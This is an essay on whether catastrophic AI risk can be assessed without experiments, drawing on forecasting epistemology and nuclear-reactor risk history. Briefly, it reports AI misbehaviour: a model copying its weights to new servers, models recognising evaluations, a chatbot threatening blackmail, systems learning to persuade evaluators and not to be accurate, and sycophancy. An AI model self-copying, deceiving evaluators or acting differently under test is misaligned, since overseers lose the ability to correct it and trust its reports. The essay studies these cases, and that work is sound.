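# Can the risks of advanced AI be studied rigorously when no experiments are possible?

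## What about the risks of advanced AI cannot be tested?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence systems that can do much of what skilled people do, or more. The term covers the most capable chatbots and software agents now in use, as well as more powerful systems that may come later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines two higher levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and artificial superintelligence is AI that can do any cognitive work far better than humans can.

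Researchers who study the gravest dangers of advanced AI worry most about three outcomes. One is misuse, in which people use a working system to do harm. This has already happened. According to Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that attackers had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025.

Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Full loss of control remains hypothetical, but researchers have observed parts of it in laboratories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a model copied code and weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does) to new servers when it had the opportunity. The researchers had presented the files to the model as its own. The fear is that a system could copy itself across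 machines its makers cannot find and keep running after they try to shut it down.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports no common, clear definition of loss of control in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The definition affects what can be tested. If an engineer watched a model ignore a shutdown command for ten minutes in a sealed laboratory, that would arguably count as loss of control under the European wording, but a test like this cannot demonstrate a loss that people are unable to undo.

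Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, makes loss of control more likely. An early version of one leading chatbot wrote to a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", which nobody had designed it to do. Misalignment can arise without anything like hostility, because developers often train a system on a measurable substitute for what they want, and the system gets good at the substitute. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate.

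People could gradually lose influence, without any attack or rebellious machine, by handing over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. In a small example from medicine, a study in the same report found that a group of clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with AI support. One clinic can repair such a loss easily enough, but the worry is that the same drift could happen across companies, courts and ministries at once.

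Any of these could in principle grow into an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three such outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors cannot repair, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence that might leave everyone alive and even prosperous. They rightly insist that a terrible disaster is not by itself any of these. People live in many places and under very different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, not just show that AI could black out a continent.

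### Four obstacles to experiment

In ordinary safety research, researchers test a system and, if the test goes badly, try another way of building it and test that. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI safety seems hard to measure*, wishes AI research could work this way, as he thinks car safety research mostly does. Four separate obstacles prevent researchers from studying the worst AI risks this way.

Most obviously, the machines people fear most cannot be tested because they do not exist yet. Adam Shimi, a researcher in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the ends people intend), has likened the job to curing a disease that has not appeared. A doctor in that position has no patients to examine and no way to find out whether a drug works. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (adamShimi, 2022), he says the field lacks direct access, the ability to probe the phenomenon itself and collect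 data before settling on a theory. Geologists and archaeologists cannot rerun the past either, but they can study the rocks and potsherds that remain from it, while alignment researchers have no such evidence from the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can check forecasters' record on AGI, because AGI has not arrived.

The disease comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because today's models resemble the advanced systems in question and researchers can study them. How much can be learned from that resemblance is disputed, and most of the value of research on current models depends on the answer.

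The outcome may also be irreversible. Shimi illustrates the problem with the Apollo programme. The Saturn V rocket's engines shook, secondary engines blew up, and metal sheets warped under simulated extremes of temperature. Engineers tested everything in as many conditions as they could, fixed what broke and tested again. That method assumes safe iteration, meaning that people can try again after a failure, which would be impossible after an existential catastrophe.

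Shimi's case rests on the strong assumption that a system could reshape the world on a massive scale without anyone being able to interrupt it. If dangerous systems instead arrive gradually, and fail in ways that people notice and survive, iteration becomes possible again. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how much its model GPT-4o flattered users, to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The failure was serious, but people could still find the fault. Some experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in more capable systems too, while others think outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

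Engineers can test for irreversible harms, such as deaths in car crashes, by using dummies in place of passengers. A very capable AI system is harder to test safely because building it may itself create the danger. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the core of the problem "generalization without room for mistakes", meaning that developers need a system to reject catastrophic options but cannot safely test for that behaviour directly.

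Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system would escape correction if it could. Giving it a real opportunity is dangerous because it may actually escape. She can use a fake opportunity instead, but the result is informative only if the system treats it as real. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so she can no longer assume that it will. She therefore observes what the system does when it has no real chance of escape, and has to infer what it would do if it had one.

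The remaining obstacle is that there is only one world, so there is no control group. A drug trial works because some patients go without the drug. If people's influence over their own institutions shrinks over the next twenty years, researchers will have no world without AI to compare with ours, so they won't be able to see whether that influence would have shrunk anyway. Comparing countries is a partial substitute, since more than half the population uses AI in some of them and probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But those countries also differ in wealth, schooling and much else, and they trade with one another, so the effects of AI cross borders. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers lack empirical methods for detecting or measuring such society-wide effects on human autonomy.

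Researchers could get around some of these obstacles if each were the only one. If the only problem were that the system does not exist yet, they could wait until it did. Some people propose this, but Shimi replies that waiting helps only those who can tolerate mistakes once the system exists. He also expects other habits of scientific thought to fail. One is the assumption that present behaviour, suitably averaged, predicts future behaviour. This works for gas in a box, but a system that pushes hard towards a goal brings about states of the world that used to be vanishingly rare, and an average over the present gives those states almost no weight. Another is the assumption that a system responds to interference in a simple way. When cancer researchers block only part of a tumour's signalling pathways, for example, the tumour may adapt to use the rest.

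Shimi says that none of these failures is unique to AI. Distributed computing, sociology and the prevention of nuclear war each face one or more of them, but he thinks it is unusual to face them all together. He asks only that people argue about the assumptions instead of adopting them without noticing, not that they accept the whole list. That seems a fair request even to someone who thinks most of the assumptions will hold.

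### Which questions remain open to experiment

Despite these obstacles, experiments are possible for some questions about advanced AI, though not for others, so it helps to sort the questions by what could answer them. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes, each further from direct evidence than the one before.

Some questions can be tested now, such as whether a model helps a novice with a laboratory task. Researchers can recruit people without training, give the model to half of them, and compare how far each half gets. Casper and Mindermann call this an uplift study, and AI developers have used the method to see whether models help people plan biological attacks. None of the four obstacles applies, because the model exists, the task can be harmless, nobody has to build anything more dangerous than what is already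 on sale, and the people without the model are the control group.

The other feared outcomes also raise questions of this kind. A randomised experiment with 2,784 participants found that people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort, which bears on how people might gradually lose influence. A large competition found more than 60,000 ways around the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use, which bears on misuse.

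These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot rule one out, because a better prompt or an extra tool might reveal an ability that the testers missed. Casper and Mindermann therefore treat the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst that the model could do.

Researchers can study other questions about future systems by experimenting on a weaker stand-in. For example, to learn whether a trained-in bad habit spreads, they can train a present-day model to have one narrow fault and then look for trouble in unrelated tasks. Their findings about that model can be as solid as any other laboratory result, but extending them to a much more capable model is an inference that nobody can check until that model exists. The same limit applies to tests of whether models resist shutdown or replicate themselves. Casper and Mindermann read such results as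 early evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. They still think the results take the subject beyond pure speculation. That seems right, since a laboratory could refute a sceptic who said five years ago that no model would ever interfere with its own oversight.

That leaves the questions that only the event would settle. Would a far more capable system escape correction? Would the survivors of a catastrophe rebuild? At what point does delegated authority become impossible to take back? For these the premise that no experiments are possible holds, and some bookkeeping by Sienicki and Sienicki helps to show how much of the total risk it touches. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about, let E be an existential outcome, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome once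 C has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C).$$

Experiments on present systems provide evidence about P(C), or at least about some of the steps that lead to C, but very little about Q. Recovery exercises and local disasters provide weak evidence about Q, but extrapolating from them to a whole civilisation requires assumptions about which resources would survive and what would depend on them. The lack of a control group is most serious for the last term, which covers routes that involve no catastrophe, such as a slow and permanent loss of influence.

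Even if a catastrophe happened, it would prove that one was possible, but not how probable it had been. A century without one would be consistent with a small risk, but also with a large risk and good luck.

Questions move between these groups as systems improve. Self-copying, once a subject of thought experiments, is now tested in laboratories. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require a system with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against its overseers, and an opportunity to do so. Testers can measure abilities on each new model and study tendencies in contrived situations, but opportunity depends on choices that companies and governments have yet to make. Testers also cannot test whether people would permanently lose control once all three components were present. Despite the experiments they list, Casper and Mindermann still describe assessing that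 risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

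## What can rigour mean when no experiment can settle the question?

Some critics think untestable predictions are not science. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He asked people who warn that AI could destroy humanity: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. By his account, the usual answer was that he couldn't prove the catastrophe wouldn't happen, and he called the position non-scientific.

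The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the essay, they rely on vague theoretical arguments where a reader would expect evidence, and nearly every chapter of their book opens with an allegory or is fiction throughout. One of the book's three parts is entirely a story about an imaginary AI called Sable.

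### What falsifiability rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. "All swans are white" meets this standard because one black swan would refute it. A horoscope predicting "changes in your life" does not, because no possible event would count against it.

A flat prediction of doom does surprisingly well by this standard. If someone says that AI will kill everyone by 2100, anyone alive in 2101 will know that the claim was false, though nobody could ever confirm it. But the result of this test arrives too late to help anyone decide what to do now.

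Probabilities are harder to test, because neither survival nor extinction could refute a 10% estimate of the risk of extinction. Weather forecasters can be tested because they make a forecast every day. If it rains on half the days they gave a 30% chance of rain, their calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often the events then happen) is poor. A forecast about this century isn't part of a series like that, so it can't be checked in the same way.

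All this applies equally to reassuring forecasts. Andreessen writes that AI "will not destroy the world", but he can't test that claim any better than his opponents can test theirs. One of his reasons, though, is that people own and control AI like any other technology, and researchers can investigate whether people do control it.

The same approach answers much of his criticism. A typical argument for catastrophe has several premises: that developers will build far more capable systems, that training will leave some of them with goals nobody intended, that such systems will resist correction, and that people will fail to stop them. Most of these premises lead to predictions about systems that exist or soon will. If misalignment became rarer with every generation of models, for example, that would be evidence against the second premise. Laboratory findings, such as the model copying its own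 weights, are modest evidence for the third.

Testing an argument's premises does not test its conclusion. If a premise turns out to be false, the argument fails, but a catastrophe could still happen in another way. If every premise holds for present systems, someone still has to argue that it will hold for much stronger ones. It is also easy to cheat by adding a new premise whenever an old one fails. Andreessen is right about anyone who does that. Researchers can avoid this by saying in advance which results would lower their estimate of the risk, and by roughly how much.

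### Prediction without laws

Long before anyone worried about AI, philosophers worried about sciences that cannot predict the way physics does. An astronomer uses the same equations to explain last year's eclipse and to predict next year's. *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* calls the general idea the "covering-law" model. In this model, explaining an event means deriving it from laws and starting conditions, and predicting it means making the same derivation before it happens. On this view, people who lack the laws have no legitimate basis for making predictions.

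Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, agreed that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences, but denied it for the inexact ones. In the version published the following year by RAND, the American research organisation where both men worked, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) counted engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact.

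Medicine makes this plausible. An experienced nurse may correctly predict that a patient will get worse tonight, even though she cannot derive the prediction from any law or fully explain how she knows. A pathologist may explain a death that no doctor could have foreseen. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, list local, tacit and personal knowledge like the nurse's among the things Helmer thought forecasting needs.

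If prediction does not require laws, it can use other methods. Helmer and Rescher proposed the systematic use of expert judgement and what they called pseudo-experimentation, meaning simulations and games in which people act out a situation that nobody can stage in reality. RAND had already developed the Delphi procedure, in which experts answer questions in rounds and revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons.

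Their argument allows researchers to use these tools, but it is not evidence that the tools work. The nurse has seen hundreds of patients get better or worse and has learned from her mistakes. An expert on existential risk has seen no existential catastrophes, so it is unclear what her tacit knowledge would be about. It might concern the parts of the problem she sees often, such as how AI models respond to training or how companies behave under pressure.

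### Questions that science can ask but not answer

In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called a question trans-scientific if it is a question of fact that scientists can state in scientific terms but cannot answer.

In one of his examples, a dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the natural rate of mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that regulators then accepted for groups of people, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Confirming so small an effect directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and still 195 million at 60%.

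The probability of a catastrophic reactor accident is a closer parallel to AI risk. Engineers can draw a tree of possible accidents, look up how often each component fails and combine the figures, as the Reactor Safety Study later did for American power stations. Weinberg distrusted such estimates, which were about one accident in ten million years of operation, because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. He wrote that checking the figure directly would mean running perhaps 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

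Even that would not be enough. Ten million reactor-years at that rate would produce one accident on average, but there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten million, the operators would need a run of n reactor-years without an accident such that

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^n \le 0.05,$$

which gives about 30 million years. Most disputes about AI catastrophe concern probabilities much larger than this, but nobody can run a thousand copies of the world side by side.

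Weinberg wanted scientists to answer every part of a question that science can answer, and then to say openly where their science stops. One scientific question is what would happen if all the safety rods in a reactor failed just as its turbine cut out, and Weinberg thought it beyond dispute that the result would be a catastrophe without further countermeasures. But whether all the rods could ever fail together is a trans-scientific question, and well-qualified experts disagreed about it. The questions about AI that only the event itself would settle are also trans-scientific in Weinberg's terms.

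Weinberg also noticed that once people start to discuss an unlikely event in public, it seems more plausible than the experts who cautiously raised it had meant. Anyone who has read a vivid story about a fictional AI should probably bear that in mind. He still thought the noisy American debate had done more good than harm, because it had made reactors safer.

*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal that published Weinberg's paper of the same name, accepts his concept but objects that he conflated questions the methods of science inherently cannot answer with questions that are unanswerable only because of the limits of what scientists know at the time. This objection seems right, and Weinberg's own paper supports it, since he notes that computers had made possible calculations in social science that once needed more workers than anyone had.

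Researchers could not find out whether AI models can copy themselves until laboratories had models to test. Better instruments, however, will not make it any easier to observe how likely our one world was to go wrong. A researcher who calls a question untestable should say whether she means for now or in principle, because waiting for better methods makes sense only in the first case.

### Why the past is easier than the future

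Hardly anyone calls geology or palaeontology unscientific, and the philosopher Carol Cleland explained why in papers of the early 2000s. She argued that historical scientists compare rival explanations and search for a "smoking gun", a trace that favours one of them. For example, some researchers blamed volcanoes for the extinction of the dinosaurs and others blamed an asteroid. Geologists then found evidence for the asteroid in rock from the time of the extinction: a layer of iridium, which is rare in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites, and grains of quartz that only a violent shock could have deformed.

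Cleland traced the success of this method to an asymmetry in time. An event usually leaves many traces, and a few of them are enough to identify it. After a forest fire, an investigator who finds ash, charred trunks and melted bottles can identify the fire without the rest of the evidence. But someone who watches a lit match fall into dry grass cannot tell whether the forest will burn, because that depends on the wind, the damp and who is nearby. *Science and Its Limits*, an essay on the difficulties of regulators, similarly notes that science can often analyse a rare event afterwards, such as the dinosaurs' extinction, but has great trouble predicting when one will occur.

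A catastrophe that has not happened leaves no physical evidence like the iridium from an asteroid impact. The closest substitute is evidence from near misses. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, the chance of a century without a hit is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67%. People who counted only the hits in that century would therefore probably see none and underestimate the risk. They could make a better estimate by also counting the asteroids that passed close by.

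This works because a near miss and a hit come from the same process and differ only slightly in the path of the rock. It is much less clear that today's AI incidents are related to a future loss of control in this way. The historical record also lacks the cases that would be most useful, because if a past event had killed everyone, nobody would be here to find the traces.

### Sixty-seven attempts at a number

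Researchers have made quantitative claims about existential risks even though no experiment can settle them. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from volcanoes to AI. It evaluates the methods behind them, and some that nobody had yet used for this purpose, on four criteria: rigour, how well the method handles uncertainty, whether a small research group could manage it, and whether policymakers could use the result. Rigour here means making good use of limited evidence, including evidence that arrives later.

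| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (similar, but the causes can affect one another) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
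| Adapting existing large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some experts more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

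They concluded that no single method is best and that researchers should choose according to their purpose and resources. The grades are informal judgements, so small differences between rows mean little.

The review's findings about practice are more worrying. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. One of the AI sources relied on opinion even though it used a formal structure, a fault tree. Beard and colleagues also describe two estimates of the risk that research on dangerous influenza strains would cause a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker is infected by the chance that containment then fails, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

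Seth Baum, a risk analyst, observes in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the methods with good grades for rigour, uncertainty and usefulness tend to be hard to use. This weakens the finding that no method is best overall, because that finding depends on counting ease of use as a merit. Without that criterion, adapting a large-scale model comes first or joint first on everything. However, this method requires a good model to adapt. Climate scientists and astronomers have such models, but nobody has an equally well-tested model of how advanced AI will affect the world.

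Baum also questioned how often anyone needs a numerical estimate of the risk. If a precaution lowers a risk and has no drawbacks, it is worth taking whether the risk is large or small. Decision-makers also often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. But most precautions against AI risk have drawbacks, so decision-makers sometimes have to consider the size of the risk.

Beard and colleagues complain that many researchers did not explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty, although either would have taken little extra effort. They suspect that researchers were worried about their reputations. An expert who admits doubt may seem less credible, and one who shows her reasoning makes it easier for others to find any mistakes in it.

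### Five working tests

None of this replaces experiment, but it suggests some questions to ask of research done without it. Does the researcher state her assumptions? Can other people follow her steps? Would new evidence change her answer? Do independent lines of support lead to the same conclusion? Has she made shorter-term predictions that someone has scored for accuracy?

Weinberg's mouse example shows how much an unstated assumption can hide. He said that his estimate of half a per cent assumed an effect proportional to the dose, and he mentioned indirect evidence that the effect might instead grow with the square of the dose. Both curves can pass through the same measured point at 30 roentgens, but at the low dose the squared curve gives an increase of 0.0025%, 200 times smaller. Anyone who extends a result from today's models to much more capable ones is also assuming how the result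 changes with capability, and readers need to know what that assumption is.

The influenza estimates show that teams can still disagree when their steps are traceable, but a reader can see which of the two factors they disagreed about and look for evidence on it. If two experts give only their final figures, such as 5% and 50%, a reader can't tell what evidence to look for.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact meaning to sensitivity. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

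$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of training produces models that resist correction. She thinks a planned test would find resistance with probability 0.8 if this hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' rule then requires her to raise her estimate to 50% if the test finds resistance and lower it to about 6% if it doesn't. She breaks the rule if she would raise her estimate after the first result but not lower it after the second. Falsification in Popper's sense is the extreme case, in which the observed result has zero probability if the hypothesis is true.

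Careful people can apply this formula to the same evidence and still disagree, because they start from different probabilities. A colleague who began at 1% would reach only about 4% after the same positive result. In most sciences such differences fade as evidence accumulates, but Beard and colleagues point out that evidence on existential risk is sparse, so the starting point matters much more.

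It is easy to overestimate how independent pieces of evidence are. The iridium and the shocked quartz were separate traces, and each could have turned out differently, but a survey of experts and a model whose inputs come from the same experts are nearly one piece of evidence. Researchers have often run their surveys at conferences, where the participants have just been listening to one another, and Beard and colleagues doubt that even anonymous online surveys would ensure independence in such a close-knit community.

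The remaining test is to check a forecaster's short-term predictions, which provides some of what experiment would have. Forecasters with views about 2100 usually have views about next year too, and those can be graded with a scoring rule, a formula that rates a probability once the outcome is known. But the accuracy of even the best forecasters in one large tournament fell significantly on questions more than twelve months ahead, and Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to work out how success over one year relates to success over many. A good record on near questions is therefore only a weak reason to trust someone's view of the end of the century, though a bad one is a good reason to discount it.

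## How have other fields assessed disasters they could not stage?

Reactor engineers, military planners and astronomers have had to estimate the risk of disasters that nobody could stage as experiments. Some of their estimates are now fifty years old, so they can be compared with what has happened since.

### How engineers build up the probability of a meltdown

Reactor engineers most feared a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material may escape the surrounding building. Their early estimates of its probability differed greatly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two from the mid-1960s. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, based partly on judgement, put the yearly probability between one in a hundred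 million and one in ten million billion.

In 1962 engineers at Bell Labs devised a more orderly method, the fault tree, for the American missile programme. An analyst starts with the accident and works backwards, asking at each step what would have to go wrong to cause it. If several things must all fail, she joins them with an AND gate and, if the failures are independent, multiplies their probabilities. If any one failure would be enough, she uses an OR gate and adds the probabilities if they are small.

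Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and both run off one power supply. Each pump fails to start one time in a hundred, and the power supply fails one time in a thousand. Emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or the power supply does, which has a probability of

$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011.$$

The power supply accounts for about nine-tenths of this, so buying a third pump would hardly help. An engineer could learn that from the tree even if all the figures were somewhat wrong.

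An event tree runs forwards. It starts with something going wrong, such as a leaking pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Say that a pipe leaks once in 100 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and that the core melts if emergency cooling then fails. A European study of 1995, which Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, describes, gave the containment building an 80% chance of holding the radiation in after a melt. With that figure, the frequency of a melt followed by a release is

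$$0.01 \times 0.0011 \times 0.2 = 2.2 \times 10^{-6}$$

per reactor-year, or about once in 450,000 reactor-years. The 0.0011 in this calculation came from the fault tree, and each probability assumes that everything earlier on the branch has already happened.

The result is badly wrong if the failures are not independent. If one pump failure in ten comes from a manufacturing defect that disables both pumps, they fail together about once in a thousand times instead of once in ten thousand. A defect of this kind once disabled the emergency shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Engineers argued for years about how likely a reactor was to need an emergency shutdown and not get one. According to Wellock, General Electric put the odds below one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

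### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the risk of a major accident. The resulting Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) employed nearly 60 experts and was the first to combine fault trees and event trees. Officials hoped it would reassure the public. In May 1973, before he had done much work on the fault trees, Rasmussen gave officials a rough figure of one in a million for a serious core melt. The draft of August 1974 put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, about 60 times higher.

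That change is some of the best evidence for the method, because the sponsors of the analysis had neither expected nor wanted its result. The analysis also moved attention away from the spectacular accidents that regulators had planned for, since most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems together.

The final report of 1975 had a median estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Wellock describes what followed in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation. Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. In 1978, his committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also found that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error and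 that the "soothing tones" of the summary hid the uncertainty. The NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

How surprising was that? If melts happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one in n reactor-years is

$$1 - e^{-rn}.$$

Sources disagree about n, the number of reactor-years before the accident. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a forum post written for a project on whether people can know what to do about AI, counted 500. A commenter replied that the worldwide total looked more like 1,000 to 1,500. *Science and Its Limits* gives 700 for light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled kind that Rasmussen studied, and this is probably the fairest figure to compare with his estimate. Rasmussen argued that his estimate might be wrong by a factor of about ten either way, so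 the table also shows the top of his range.

| Reactor-years before the accident | Chance of a melt at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of a melt at 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 700 | 3.4% | 30% |
| 1,500 | 7.2% | 53% |

The accident was a considerable surprise if the median rate was correct, but unremarkable if the true rate was at the top of the range. By Bayes' rule, a meltdown within 700 reactor-years favours the higher rate over the median by nearly nine to one. One accident is not much evidence, but it suggests that readers should have paid more attention to Rasmussen's error range than to his headline figure.

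Rasmussen's team had analysed only two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and the Three Mile Island reactor differed from both. *Science and Its Limits* attributes most of the discrepancy to this difference, though only in retrospect. This explanation means the arithmetic was not mainly at fault, but it also shows how risky it was to apply results from two plants to a whole country's reactors.

The study did much better on how an accident would happen. It identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes of a meltdown, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. According to the forum post, such successes deserve scepticism because the study made small predictions across 21 volumes, and anyone could pick out the ones that came true. That objection is fair for the study's mention of tidal waves, which some readers connected with Fukushima, but less convincing for small leaks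 and operator errors, which the study had ranked among the main causes before the accident.

About 15 years later, analysts returned to the same two plants. Their median estimates in the NRC's *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage* were lower, partly because the owners had improved the plants. But the analysts also found failures that Rasmussen's team had missed, such as leaking seals on the coolant pumps, which contributed to a tenfold increase in the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry. They advised caution about any figure below one in 100,000 reactor-years, because events that nobody had considered could easily matter more than the ones they had included.

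### Arguments over the count

Engineers can check estimates like these as reactors accumulate years of operation, but the checks have been contentious. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article that shares the study's official number, used the records of commercial and US Navy reactors to argue that Rasmussen's median could be too low by no more than a factor of four. *Science and Its Limits* added that light-water reactors had run for another 1,500 reactor-years after Three Mile Island without a core melt. If the true rate had been one in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of going that long without one would have been 22%.

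Lévêque counted 11 partial or total core melts in 14,400 reactor-years worldwide, including three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 1,300 reactor-years, whereas safety assessments generally predicted between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000. Bad luck is a poor explanation for this gap. Even at one per 10,000, the expected number of melts would be 1.44. If the three at Fukushima count as one accident, because one earthquake and tsunami caused them all, the chance of nine or more accidents would still be about one in 50,000.

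The observed rate of melts is about six times the upper limit in a 1990 NRC study of Surry, so the margin of error that a defender of the assessments might point to does not cover the gap. The study gave a 5% chance that the plant's true rate was above 1.3 melts per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one per 7,700. Lévêque misplaces a decimal point and converts this limit to one per 769, which would put the observed record inside the predicted range.

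A more reasonable objection is that Surry does not represent reactors worldwide since the 1950s. Lévêque's count includes a reactor that melted in 1959 and the Chernobyl reactor, which had no containment building. The dispute is over the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the frequency of a new event.

Shrader-Frechette (2011), in *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events*, accused the nuclear industry of trimming the data by counting only famous accidents at commercial plants. She counted 26 core melts (her list has 25), including eight on Soviet submarines and several in research reactors. She divided that count by the 442 power reactors then in the world to get "roughly a 6% probability". She is right that the industry never explained what made a melt "major". However, her calculation includes submarines in the numerator but not the denominator, and it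 has no time period, so it can't be compared with a yearly rate.

She also reports a more damaging check on the Reactor Safety Study. In 1982 Roger Cooke compared the study's estimates for various kinds of reactor accident with frequencies from operating experience. None of the observed frequencies fell within the study's 90% intervals, which should have contained about nine in ten of them.

Fukushima involved both missing branches and bad inputs. Safety assessments generally assumed that a plant would get its electricity back within 24 hours, but the earthquake brought down the grid, the tsunami flooded the backup generators, and the plant had no supply for 11 days. The official estimate for an earthquake above magnitude 8 at the site was less than one in 50,000 years, although historians had identified six on that coast since 869. Comparing that estimate with the historical record would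 have revealed the second mistake without an experiment.

### Nuclear war, where the other side reacts

People who study nuclear war have far less data. Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, in 1945, against an enemy that had none. Sixty-six years without a nuclear war would rule out only an annual risk above about 4.4%, with 95% confidence, and almost everyone in the debate believes the risk is lower than that.

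Martin Hellman has suggested using near misses to learn more from this record, as astronomers can with asteroids that pass close by. He compares the 66 years to coin tosses that all came up tails, including one that teetered on its edge first. That toss represents the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. One such crisis in 66 years, with a one-in-three chance of war, would by itself imply an average risk of about 0.5% a year. This estimate is weak because the one in three was a participant's guess about something that did not happen.

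At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) examined whether analysts could assess these risks better. The committee concluded that direct evidence is fundamentally lacking and that, for some parts of the problem, experts' judgements are often all that analysts have. It warned readers not to take those judgements at face value. In one study the report cites, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. The true value fell outside 41% of the ranges, and still outside 23% after a round of feedback.

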